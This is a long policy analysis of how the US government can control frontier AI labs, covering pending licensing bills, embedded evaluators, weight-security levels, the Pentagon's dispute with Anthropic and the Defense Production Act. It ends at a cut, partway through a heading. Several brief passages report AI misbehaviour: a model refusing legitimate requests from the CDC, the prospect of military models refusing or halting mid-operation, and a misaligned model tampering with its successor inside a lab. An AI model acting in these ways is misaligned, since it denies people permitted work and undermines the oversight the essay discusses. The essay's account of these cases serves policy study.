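Three bills in Congress would give the government legal power to block the release of dangerous AI models. Hashim and colleagues find that the bills have a similar structure, with a new regulator in the Commerce Department setting up a system for evaluating advanced models. None would override stronger state laws. The table also includes a draft from Senate negotiators and two laws already in force.

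| Bill or law | Who tests the model | Can officials stop a release? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | Yes, if the model is dangerous | Revised version of a bill from July |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Yes, and no model comes out without approval | New Senate bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators | Yes, if the model seems unacceptably dangerous | Discussion draft |
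| Senate negotiators' draft | In dispute as of September | Yes, but the company could go to court | No published text as of September |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | No | In force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act | The developer, and the European Commission if it chooses | Not beforehand, but the Commission can require a withdrawal | Enforcement powers since August 2026 |

MONITOR is the only one of these bills that would create a full licence. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues observe that it would in effect put the administration's present practice into law. The developer would then bear any losses from agency delays, even if the model turned out to be harmless.

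The FRONTIER Act, led by Representative Lori Trahan, would prescribe the least. Its July version covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026), the same threshold Biden used. Fathom, a group that supports the bill, describes the bill's standard as the "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". Competing private verifiers would work out how to test for that. The government would license the verifiers rather than the models, and could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved unreliable. The revised version still has no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues.

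The July text of the FRONTIER Act let the commerce secretary suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Breaking such an order could bring a civil penalty of up to $10 million and up to ten years in prison, according to a summary by the policy-tracking site PRIA. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats as sponsors of the July bill, which also overrode some state laws. Trahan has since lost some support. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the July version with her, has not formally joined the revised one.

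The SAFE AI Act goes the furthest of the three and is the only one with current sponsors from both parties. Government evaluators working inside the companies would test models before internal use and again before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release. Developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed third parties.

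The act would also cover decisions that a release veto does not. CAISI, whose tests are now voluntary, could require companies to maintain a given level of human oversight, and to set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the inputs used to develop them. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. A state with that power could slow a company's progress without blocking a product.

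Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, but the commerce secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would begin almost immediately. In the meantime, the government would have the act's bluntest power without most of the testing that could help it decide when to use that power. Hashim and colleagues regard the delay as the draft's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing.

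The clearest right of appeal is in the draft that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September. According to a Reuters report summarized in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe models, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. Unlike the three newer bills, the draft would override state AI laws. The negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government should hold or who should run the tests.

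None of this is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a new Congress under Democratic control.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the Act gives no official the power to block a model's release. New York and Illinois have since also enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). California is still deciding how to apply its law, and Ziosi and colleagues expect its choices to influence AI governance elsewhere in the United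 States and abroad (*Trust but Verify*, 2026).

An earlier and much stronger California bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and would have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, according to a legislative committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025), but the law he signed a year later left every release decision with the companies.

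The European Union chose a power to recall models. In 2023 its legislators rushed to adapt their draft AI Act to generative models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The final act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the American figure, carries systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, which can be before training ends. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

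The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. The act's original timetable gave the Commission these powers from 2 August 2026. The developer still decides when to release the model, however, and if it publishes the weights, a recall will come too late to stop others from copying them.

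### Incumbents and favourites

People have long suspected that licensing protects the companies that already have a licence. If getting a model through a review cost $20 million, it would take 0.4 per cent of the budget of a developer that spends $5 billion a year, and 20 per cent of the budget of one that spends $100 million. OpenAI added to this suspicion in 2023 when, as CSIS notes, it openly advocated licensing for powerful models. It was already one of the leading developers at the time.

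The usual answer is to exempt smaller companies. In the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, supporters argued that tying the rules to large investments in AI would spare smaller innovators needless paperwork. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July bill, anyone who trained a model above the threshold would have owed reports, but only developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have needed an annual audit. This protects a university lab or a small start-up, but it does less for a serious challenger, which would come under the heavier rules at about the point where it began to threaten the leaders.

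Size thresholds also do nothing about favouritism between large companies. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a government that controls a developer's access to revenue can extract concessions, which may start out in the public interest and end up restricting speech. Conner has similar fears about the present arrangement. He imagines an administration that secretly counts the Republican National Committee, but not its Democratic counterpart, as a trusted partner before an election, or a president who holds back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which his family has invested. These cases are hypothetical, but the framework's secrecy means the public might not find out if they happened.

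Conner would let the government keep its power to restrict models. He accepts that its action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But he wants Congress to put the power into law, make it temporary, and add mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. On this view, informal control already carries the dangers of licensing, and a statute would at least add some protection.

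That argument is persuasive on favouritism, but a statute has its own drawbacks. It would make binding a practice that companies might one day be able to ignore. RANE, a risk-intelligence firm, worries that official limits on releases will slow American developers and help their Chinese rivals, and a delay has that effect even when it is legal. Judicial review may also help less than it seems to, because a developer whose model will be out of date in six months gains little from winning in court after nine. A short deadline for the government's decision, with silence counting as approval, would probably help the developer more. The licence would then work as a release veto, and officials who wanted to favour one company would have to issue a refusal to the other.

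## Officials inside the company and security requirements

A release veto does not cover a developer's internal use of its own model, so a government that wants to watch or stop that use needs somebody inside the company.

The powers of officials inside a company vary widely. An inspector may look around and ask questions but can't make the company do anything. A monitor reports to an agency that can act on what the monitor finds. An appointed director or security officer can block decisions that require their consent.

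A framework discussed in June 2026 would have made government testers little more than inspectors. CAISI would have had to evaluate each model before release but could not have blocked it, and a developer could have gone ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that such a requirement constrains developers only as far as CAISI has the capacity to enforce it. An early draft of the FRONTIER Act would instead have had private verifiers monitor continuously for risks and report to CAISI at least twice a year. If they found a product too dangerous, a state or federal attorney general could have asked a court to block it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*.

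### What continuous presence adds

An agency that relies on six-monthly reports learns about an incident three months after it happens, on average, and reads only what someone chose to write down. An evaluator who works alongside the staff may hear about it the same day.

Officials inside a company can also see more than outside testers, who have often received only the final checkpoint, the version of a model about to go on sale. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why testing at that stage is too late. A misaligned model could do serious harm inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with its successor. Much of the risk also depends on company procedures, such as whether monitoring covers every internal use of a model, and testing the model alone will not reveal these. Apollo, which tests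 models for deceptive behaviour, is preparing to become an embedded evaluator and so has an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing holds anyway.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends giving evaluators "employee-like access" to a developer's systems, staff and documents. Evaluators would first examine how the company monitors its own AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned. They would publish detailed reports at least once a quarter and have a clear route for raising urgent concerns. That route matters most for state control, because an evaluator who had to wait for the next quarterly report to raise an alarming finding would still be only an inspector.

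### Nuclear plants, banks and defence contractors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s. Its rules have required plants to give them office space and the same immediate access as regular employees, and have barred plants from warning staff that an inspector is coming. To keep inspectors from growing too close to a plant, the NRC has limited a posting to seven years and forbidden its staff to own shares in the companies they regulate. Residents can't shut down a reactor themselves, but they report to the NRC, which can.

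Large American banks have had resident examiners on similar terms. They read internal risk reports, question managers and write up problems that the bank must fix. Supervisors rotate examiners between banks, and since 2004 federal law has barred senior examiners, for a year after they leave government, from taking a job at a bank they oversaw.

Foreign-owned defence contractors work under a much stronger arrangement and must limit their owners' influence before they can get classified American contracts. Under a proxy agreement, the owner hands its votes to a few American citizens who hold security clearances, have no earlier ties to the company and need the government's approval. They run the business, while the owner keeps the profits and a say over a short list of matters, such as a merger, a sale of the company or a bankruptcy filing.

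A special security agreement is milder because it lets the foreign owner keep some directors on the board. Outside directors approved by the government must outnumber them, and a board committee controls access to classified and export-controlled work. BAE Systems, a British company, runs its American subsidiary this way. Even routine visits from the parent company can require advance approval.

The contractor pays these directors, and they owe duties to the business as well as to the government. Unlike inspectors, they don't rotate. Their independence depends on how the government screens them and on the owner's inability to dismiss them without the government's consent. Some Chinese special shares also come with a board seat, which the state itself holds. American proxy holders are private citizens, so the US government can block a company's choices without having an official on its board.

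### Do resident officials go native?

In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision*, based on interviews with staff, described supervisors who deferred to the banks and feared contradicting their superiors. One recalled seeing regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Beim had no comparison group, so his interviews can't show how common the problem was or whether working inside the banks caused it.

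In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi measured leniency by comparing federal and state supervisors' ratings of the same banks. The two take turns examining many American banks on a fixed schedule. Federal supervisors downgraded banks about twice as often as state supervisors. State supervisors seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and some had fewer resources. The data did not support the obvious explanation, that state examiners were hoping for jobs in the industry.

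More attention from supervisors does seem to help. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compared the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get more of the supervisors' time, with banks of similar size in other districts. The more closely supervised banks made less risky loans and grew no more slowly. Neither study tested the effect of stationing examiners inside a bank, so the claim that this itself causes capture still rests mainly on testimony like Beim's.

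Oversight can also fail when resident officials do their job, because the agency behind them hesitates to act. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, workers discovered in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten through most of the reactor's steel lid. Resident inspectors had missed the damage, but the NRC had also let the plant postpone an inspection, which rotating the residents would not have prevented. The agency's inspector general concluded that concern for the owner's finances was a large part of the reason for the postponement.

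### Government evaluators in AI labs

The SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act) would bring this model to frontier developers. Its sponsors, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, published an outline on 19 November 2026. The outline promised "strong government oversight and due process", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Targeted News Service dates the release of the discussion draft to 2 December.

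Under the draft that Hashim and colleagues describe, the evaluators would test models even before internal use, but the commerce secretary would have the power to block a release. The evaluators would therefore be monitors, like the NRC's.

An unsigned proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), also cites as precedents the oversight of banks and nuclear plants and the Pentagon staff who oversee production inside weapons factories. Federal examiners would have full access to facilities and models, but only to look for national-security risks. Content moderation and business decisions would be off limits. That boundary would be hard to keep for decisions about releasing a model, which involve both business and security.

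Rotating evaluators would also be harder than rotating nuclear inspectors. The NRC can move an inspector among more than 50 sites, but the Institute for Security and Technology counts only about five frontier labs. An evaluator who moved from one lab to another would still know a direct competitor's research secrets, even if banned from disclosing them. If evaluators stayed at one lab, the risk of capture would grow. Labs also pay far more than the government, so they are attractive future employers for the people the government would need.

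Private evaluators have loyalty problems of their own. After several company heads called for embedded evaluators in September 2026, more than 100 researchers and practitioners signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for evaluators to have no other significant business with the labs, take no payment that depends on their findings and keep full editorial control. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some critics have attacked evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on AI risk. Government evaluators would avoid the commercial conflict, but they would answer to an administration that may favour some labs over others.

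### How a security requirement becomes control

A state can also shape a lab by telling it how to guard its model weights. The usual security scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND. It has five levels, each defined by the strongest attacker that a lab could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker the lab can probably stop | Rough scale of the attack |
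|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | Days of work, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | Weeks of work, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | Ten people for months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's routine operation | 100 people for a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state's top-priority operation | 1,000 people for years, up to $1 billion |

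Nevo and colleagues judged in 2024 that no lab could reach level 5 on RAND's security scale without help from national-security agencies. Anthropic said in May 2025 that its new safeguards were meant to stop most criminals and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that targeted it specifically. That is roughly level 3, though it falls short on insiders. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework used RAND's scale directly and recommended level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research.

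Up to about security level 3, a lab can do most of the security work itself, for example by keeping fewer copies of the model weights and giving fewer people access to them. Beyond that, it increasingly needs help that only a state can provide, including intelligence about foreign spies and background checks that use government files, and the state can attach conditions to all of this help.

**Hiring.** A security clearance is the government's finding that it can trust someone with classified information. With rare exceptions, only US citizens can get one. If the government classified a lab's weights, the lab would lose many of its researchers before vetting began. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38 per cent of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, and 37 per cent in the United States. These figures give a rough idea of how many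 people such a rule might affect, though where someone took their first degree does not establish their citizenship.

American law normally forbids employers to turn away refugees and many permanent residents in favour of citizens, but it makes an exception when a law, regulation or government contract requires citizenship. A citizens-only rule from the state therefore requires a lab to favour citizens in hiring where the law would otherwise forbid it.

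Classified work has to happen in facilities that the government has approved. If a training run fell under that rule, the lab could use only approved data centres, and officials could delay the run by delaying approval. A strict enough rule about where weights may be stored would also close the lab's main business, because a model on a network with no internet connection can't serve the public.

**Publishing.** A rule that weights must stay in guarded storage also bans releasing them openly, even if nobody wrote it for that purpose. The lab's researchers may lose some freedom to publish too. People with access to the most sensitive intelligence must submit related writing for government review, often for life. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, skipped that review when he published a book on the fall of Saigon. The government did not claim that the book contained secrets, but in 1980 the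 Supreme Court let the government take his earnings from it.

### Guarding property or choosing staff

There is a good case that security requirements merely protect the company. Stolen weights are worth billions to a rival, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind adopted security standards before any American law required them to. The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the riskiest models and the hardware they run on, but it does not have officials choose a lab's staff. Like a fire code, such a rule costs the lab money but leaves it in charge of its own decisions.

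Clearances work differently, because an official decides each person's case. In 1953 the US Navy withdrew the clearance of William Greene, the general manager of a company that made equipment for it, partly on the word of informants he could not question. His employer let him go. He had earned $18,000 a year and later worked as a draftsman for $4,400. The Supreme Court ruled for him in 1959 because neither Congress nor the president had authorized such a procedure. Contractors' employees have had better hearings since. But in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance and that a review board could not review the substance of a refusal.

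The government's power to refuse security clearances extends to the people who run the company. A contractor with access to classified information must have a cleared person in charge of the whole business and another in charge of security. If the government refuses to clear the chief executive, the company has to find a new one or give up the classified work, even if no official orders the dismissal.

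The power to grant clearances can amount to a veto over staff, and the veto is more serious when more jobs need a clearance. Suppose 500 people at a lab work with its weights and 150 of them are not citizens. If only a 40-person team on military projects needs clearances, the lab can staff that team with citizens and leave everyone else in place. If access to any frontier weights requires a clearance, the 150 non-citizens lose their jobs or move to lesser work, and the other 350 need an official's approval to keep working with the weights. That broader requirement would give the state more say over the lab's research than most board seats would. It would also cause delays, since a top-secret clearance took around eight months in early 2025.

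Companies come under the American security clearance system mainly through government contracts. A lab can avoid it by turning down classified work, if it can afford to lose the government as a customer.

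## The government as customer: exclusive contracts and blacklisting

A lab that won't accept the Pentagon's terms can lose the Pentagon's business, just as it could lose a bank's. But a government, unlike a bank, can sometimes also stop others from buying from the lab, so the lab can lose revenue that never came from the government.

A buyer can gain some control over a seller without threatening it. A customer who provides most of a company's income can ask for changes that the contract doesn't mention. The contract can give the buyer priority access to scarce computing power, or forbid sales to anyone else. It can also set how the buyer may use the product, and these terms have caused the most trouble in AI. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, described the Pentagon's demands on Anthropic as stricter than any AI regulation under consideration anywhere, according to The Argument's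 *Anthropic is somehow both too dangerous to allow*.

### The ultimatum

The fullest public account of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, issued on 27 August 2026 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users were looser than those for the public and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

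Both limits were only contractual. Once a model was running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic could not change it, switch it off or see what anyone asked it, so the company might never have found out if the military had broken the terms.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and officials asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. On 24 February he met Anthropic's Dario Amodei and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without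 the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable.

Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful.

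The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated for the Pentagon and written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei a new draft contract and told him they were "very close".

The government had used several powers at once, and they differed greatly in how many buyers they affected.

| Measure | Who could no longer buy | Position at the start of December 2026 |
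|---|---|---|
| Ending the Pentagon's own purchases | The Pentagon | Lawful, and Anthropic had offered to help with the move |
| Designation under a 2010 law | The Pentagon and its contractors, for national security systems | Judge Lin struck it down in August |
| Designation under a 2018 law | The Pentagon and its contractors, for Pentagon work | An appeals court upheld it in September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |
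| Trump's order | All federal agencies | Judge Lin blocked it |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors | Every company that does business with the military, for any purpose | Judge Lin blocked it, and the government conceded that it had no basis in statute |

Amodei had pointed out at the time that the last measure did not match the law. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), he told customers that the letter affected only their use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

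### The case for each side

The Pentagon's best argument is that elected officials are responsible for war, so a supplier that forbids lawful uses is making a decision that belongs to them. A company that sells missiles doesn't get to approve the targets. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. A commander would have good reason to refuse a weapon sold on those terms.

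The government also argued on technical grounds that nobody can fully inspect what a model has learned, so a future Claude might behave in ways that the Pentagon's tests had missed. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. There was no sign of malice, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem, but the episode shows that a model can fail its user without anyone intending it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the oral argument in May.

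Anthropic answered that it had never tried to run military operations. It objected to two broad kinds of use, based on how its own model behaved. It did not consider Claude reliable enough to kill without human control. It also argued that existing law was not written for AI, which greatly expands what a government can do with surveillance, so limiting use to what was "lawful" would protect Americans less than it seemed to. Above all, it had offered to leave. The Pentagon could have bought a model from a competitor on the terms it wanted, and Hegseth had said at the February meeting that other vendors raised no such concerns.

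Judge Lin agreed with Anthropic on nearly everything. The 2010 law concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a national security system, and she read it as covering covert attacks, not open bargaining over a contract. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government had dropped its original claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. It conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other company's model, and its remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was that it did not trust the company.

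On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result by two votes to one. The case concerned the 2018 law, which refers to sabotage or manipulation by "any person" and does not mention adversaries. The majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. A model's training alone could make it refuse, so this risk exists even if Anthropic has no hidden switch.

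That reasoning gives the state much more power over the industry than the facts of one contract suggest. Every frontier model is opaque and trained to refuse some requests. If those traits are enough to exclude a supplier that officials distrust, the defense secretary could probably bar any frontier developer from Pentagon work after a disagreement. Anthropic argued in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The majority would probably reply, also correctly, that judges are worse placed than the Pentagon to decide which software soldiers can rely on.

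Anthropic filed the petition on 13 October. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law has stayed in force because the appeals court refused in April to suspend it. The court weighed the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against judges managing the supply of military AI during an active conflict.

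The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that Congress should settle the questions about surveillance and autonomous weapons. A statute would also address the Pentagon's main complaint, because the limits would come from elected lawmakers. Companies would have less reason to write their own limits into contracts, and officials would have less reason to treat such limits as defiance.

### The arithmetic of dependence

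In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon made similar agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Anthropic reported in February 2026, two weeks before the ultimatum, that its revenue was running at about $14 billion a year. OpenAI's had passed $20 billion a year by the end of 2025. The table assumes that the Pentagon spent the full $200 million on each lab in a single year, which overstates the labs' dependence. It includes Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35 fighter, for comparison.

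| Company | Annual revenue | From the Pentagon agreement, or for Lockheed the whole US government | Share | Equivalent in days of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early 2026 | $14 billion | $0.2 billion | 1.4% | 5 |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | $20 billion | $0.2 billion | 1% | 4 |
| Lockheed Martin, 2024 | $71 billion | $52 billion | 73% | 266 |

Lockheed could not survive in its present form without the US government, and it needs the government's permission to sell fighters to anyone else. Anthropic could have replaced the Pentagon's money with about a week of ordinary sales. Both labs have grown since then, so the direct payments now matter even less.

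The threat to stop others from buying from Anthropic put far more money at risk than the loss of the Pentagon agreement. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and the government did not rebut the estimate in court. Even $2 billion would be ten times the ceiling of the Pentagon agreement. Much of that money would have come from defence contractors, who also buy AI for work unrelated to the military. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the measures. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

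Losing its cloud providers could have hurt Anthropic even more. Amazon and Google rent Anthropic much of the computing power it needs, and both sell cloud services to the military. Taken literally, Hegseth's ban would have made them choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. If they had chosen the Pentagon, Anthropic would have struggled to serve any of its customers, including those with no connection to the government.

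The Cairo Review adds that labs need government help with chips, electricity, permits and access to foreign markets. A developer that wants to build a data centre may therefore hesitate to oppose a government that can delay its power supply. Judge Lin's account of the dispute mentions no such pressure on Anthropic, so permits are only a possible source of leverage.

Nobody knows how much damage the full ban would have done, because Judge Lin suspended it on 26 March, less than four weeks after Hegseth announced it. The government later cited Anthropic's growing revenue as evidence that the company had not suffered, but Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after her order.

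The pressure did not make Anthropic drop its two limits, but it may have had more effect on Anthropic's competitors. A few hours after Hegseth's announcement, he and Sam Altman of OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for OpenAI to take Anthropic's place, according to Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*. Altman said he had received guarantees against the same two uses, but observers doubted their value because Hegseth had just refused them to Anthropic. OpenAI may have wanted the business anyway, so the deal doesn't prove that the threat worked.

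The government also depended on Anthropic, which made the company hard to boycott until its product could be replaced. In March 2026 Claude was reportedly the only AI system in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge*. This helps explain why Hegseth wanted Anthropic to keep working for six months after he had called it a threat to national security. By April the Pentagon's National Security Agency had reportedly begun to use Anthropic's Mythos.

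### What an exclusive contract would leave the company

Under the 2025 agreements, which were not exclusive for either side, the Pentagon bought from four labs and all four kept selling to the public. A state that wanted a model's abilities for itself could offer much more money for exclusivity. Whether this would amount to control depends on what the company could still refuse after signing.

| Contract | What the state gets | What the lab could still refuse |
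|---|---|---|
| Ordinary purchase | Use of a model on agreed terms | Anything outside the contract, and renewal |
| Priority access | First call on computing power when it is short | Changes to its models, but not the state's place in the queue |
| Exclusive rights to one model | A model that nobody else can use | Requests about its other models, which it can still sell |
| Exclusive supply of all models | The lab's entire output | The same things on paper, but almost nothing if it needs the income |

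A government with exclusive rights to a model decides who its customers are and whether the public ever gets it. Those rights don't let officials choose the lab's next training run or its chief executive. If the lab earns most of its money elsewhere, it can refuse a request to remove a safeguard and let the contract lapse.

A lab that sells everything it makes to the state is in a different position, because it has no other customers to fall back on. Suppose it spends $6 billion a year and has $2 billion in the bank. If the state stops paying, the lab runs out of money in four months, which is probably too little time to build a new business. When the contract comes up for renewal, officials can ask for things the first contract left out, such as a copy of the weights or a say in hiring. The lab's owners would accept almost any demand that left them better off than bankruptcy would. Such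 a lab would probably also meet the UN statisticians' dominant-customer test.

The length of the contract and the cost of leaving it matter more than the word "exclusive". A ten-year contract with guaranteed payments would protect the lab from new demands for most of that time, while a contract like the imaginary Birch's, which can be ended with 60 days' notice, would not. A large termination payment would also help, because it could cover the lab's expenses while it looked for other customers.

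An "any lawful use" clause would also prevent the lab from refusing a particular use unless it was illegal, and the government's own lawyers would usually be the first to decide whether it was. If the contract also covered the lab's whole output, the state would control who used the lab's models and what they used them for, without buying any shares in the lab.

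## Binding orders: export controls and the Defense Production Act

A lab can refuse a government contract, but American law also lets the executive command companies that have agreed to nothing. Under the Defense Production Act, officials can make a company do business with the government, and under export-control law they can make it stop supplying foreigners. The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic in February 2026 but never issued an order. In June the Commerce Department used export controls against the company, and two of its models went offline for nearly three weeks.

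### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Act in 1950, soon after the Korean War began. The original version also let the president requisition property, cap prices and wages, settle labour disputes and control consumer credit. Congress let those powers expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The government therefore can't use today's Act to seize a lab's data centres, but it can still use the Act to influence what happens in them.

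| Power | What the government can do | How it might affect AI |
|---|---|---|
| Priority order | Make a company accept a government order and fill it before others | The military gets computing time ahead of other customers |
| Allocation | Direct how companies distribute materials, services and facilities | A cloud company has to reserve some of its chips for defence work |
| Information gathering | Demand records, by subpoena if necessary | A lab has to report its training runs and safety tests |
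| Financial incentives | Lend, subsidize or promise to buy | A data centre gets help with its power supply |

A company that receives a priority order under the Defense Production Act must accept it and fill it before its other orders. If a cloud company has promised a bank the use of 10,000 chips from 1 March, and the Pentagon places a priority order for the same chips, the bank has to wait. It can't win damages for the delay, because the Act protects companies from liability for obeying an order. Wilful disobedience carries a fine of up to $10,000, which is trivial for a frontier developer, but its executives could also face up to a year in prison.

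Because allocation can affect the whole market, the Act sets a stricter test for it. Before controlling the general distribution of a material among civilians, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply. AI chips might well meet this test in a war, but a model probably wouldn't be scarce enough, since a developer can run as many copies as its hardware allows.

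Biden's 2023 reporting order for AI developers relied on the government's power to gather information under the Defense Production Act. The government also uses this power to survey whole industries. In November 2026, the Pentagon and the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers. Newsroom America lists the survey under the Act.

At the start of December 2026, all four powers in the table are in force, but only until 11 December. Congress set that date in a stopgap spending law enacted in early September and printed in the Congressional Record (2026). Without another extension, most of the Act will lapse, as it did for several weeks in October and November 2025. A few parts are permanent, including the protection from liability and the review of foreign investments.

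The president can use priority orders whenever he deems them "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", and presidents have read "national defense" broadly. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the Trump administration used the Act's financial incentives to put $42 million into a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. An order for an AI model that the military already uses in classified work would be much easier to justify as national defense.

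A House bill would narrow the power. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that priority orders would also require a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This requirement may be weaker than it looks, because the president himself declares national emergencies. The bill would also limit the president's control over civilian distribution of a material to one year, with one extension of up to 180 days. A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to none in April, but it still had no Senate counterpart in mid-August.

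### Could the Act force a developer to change its model?

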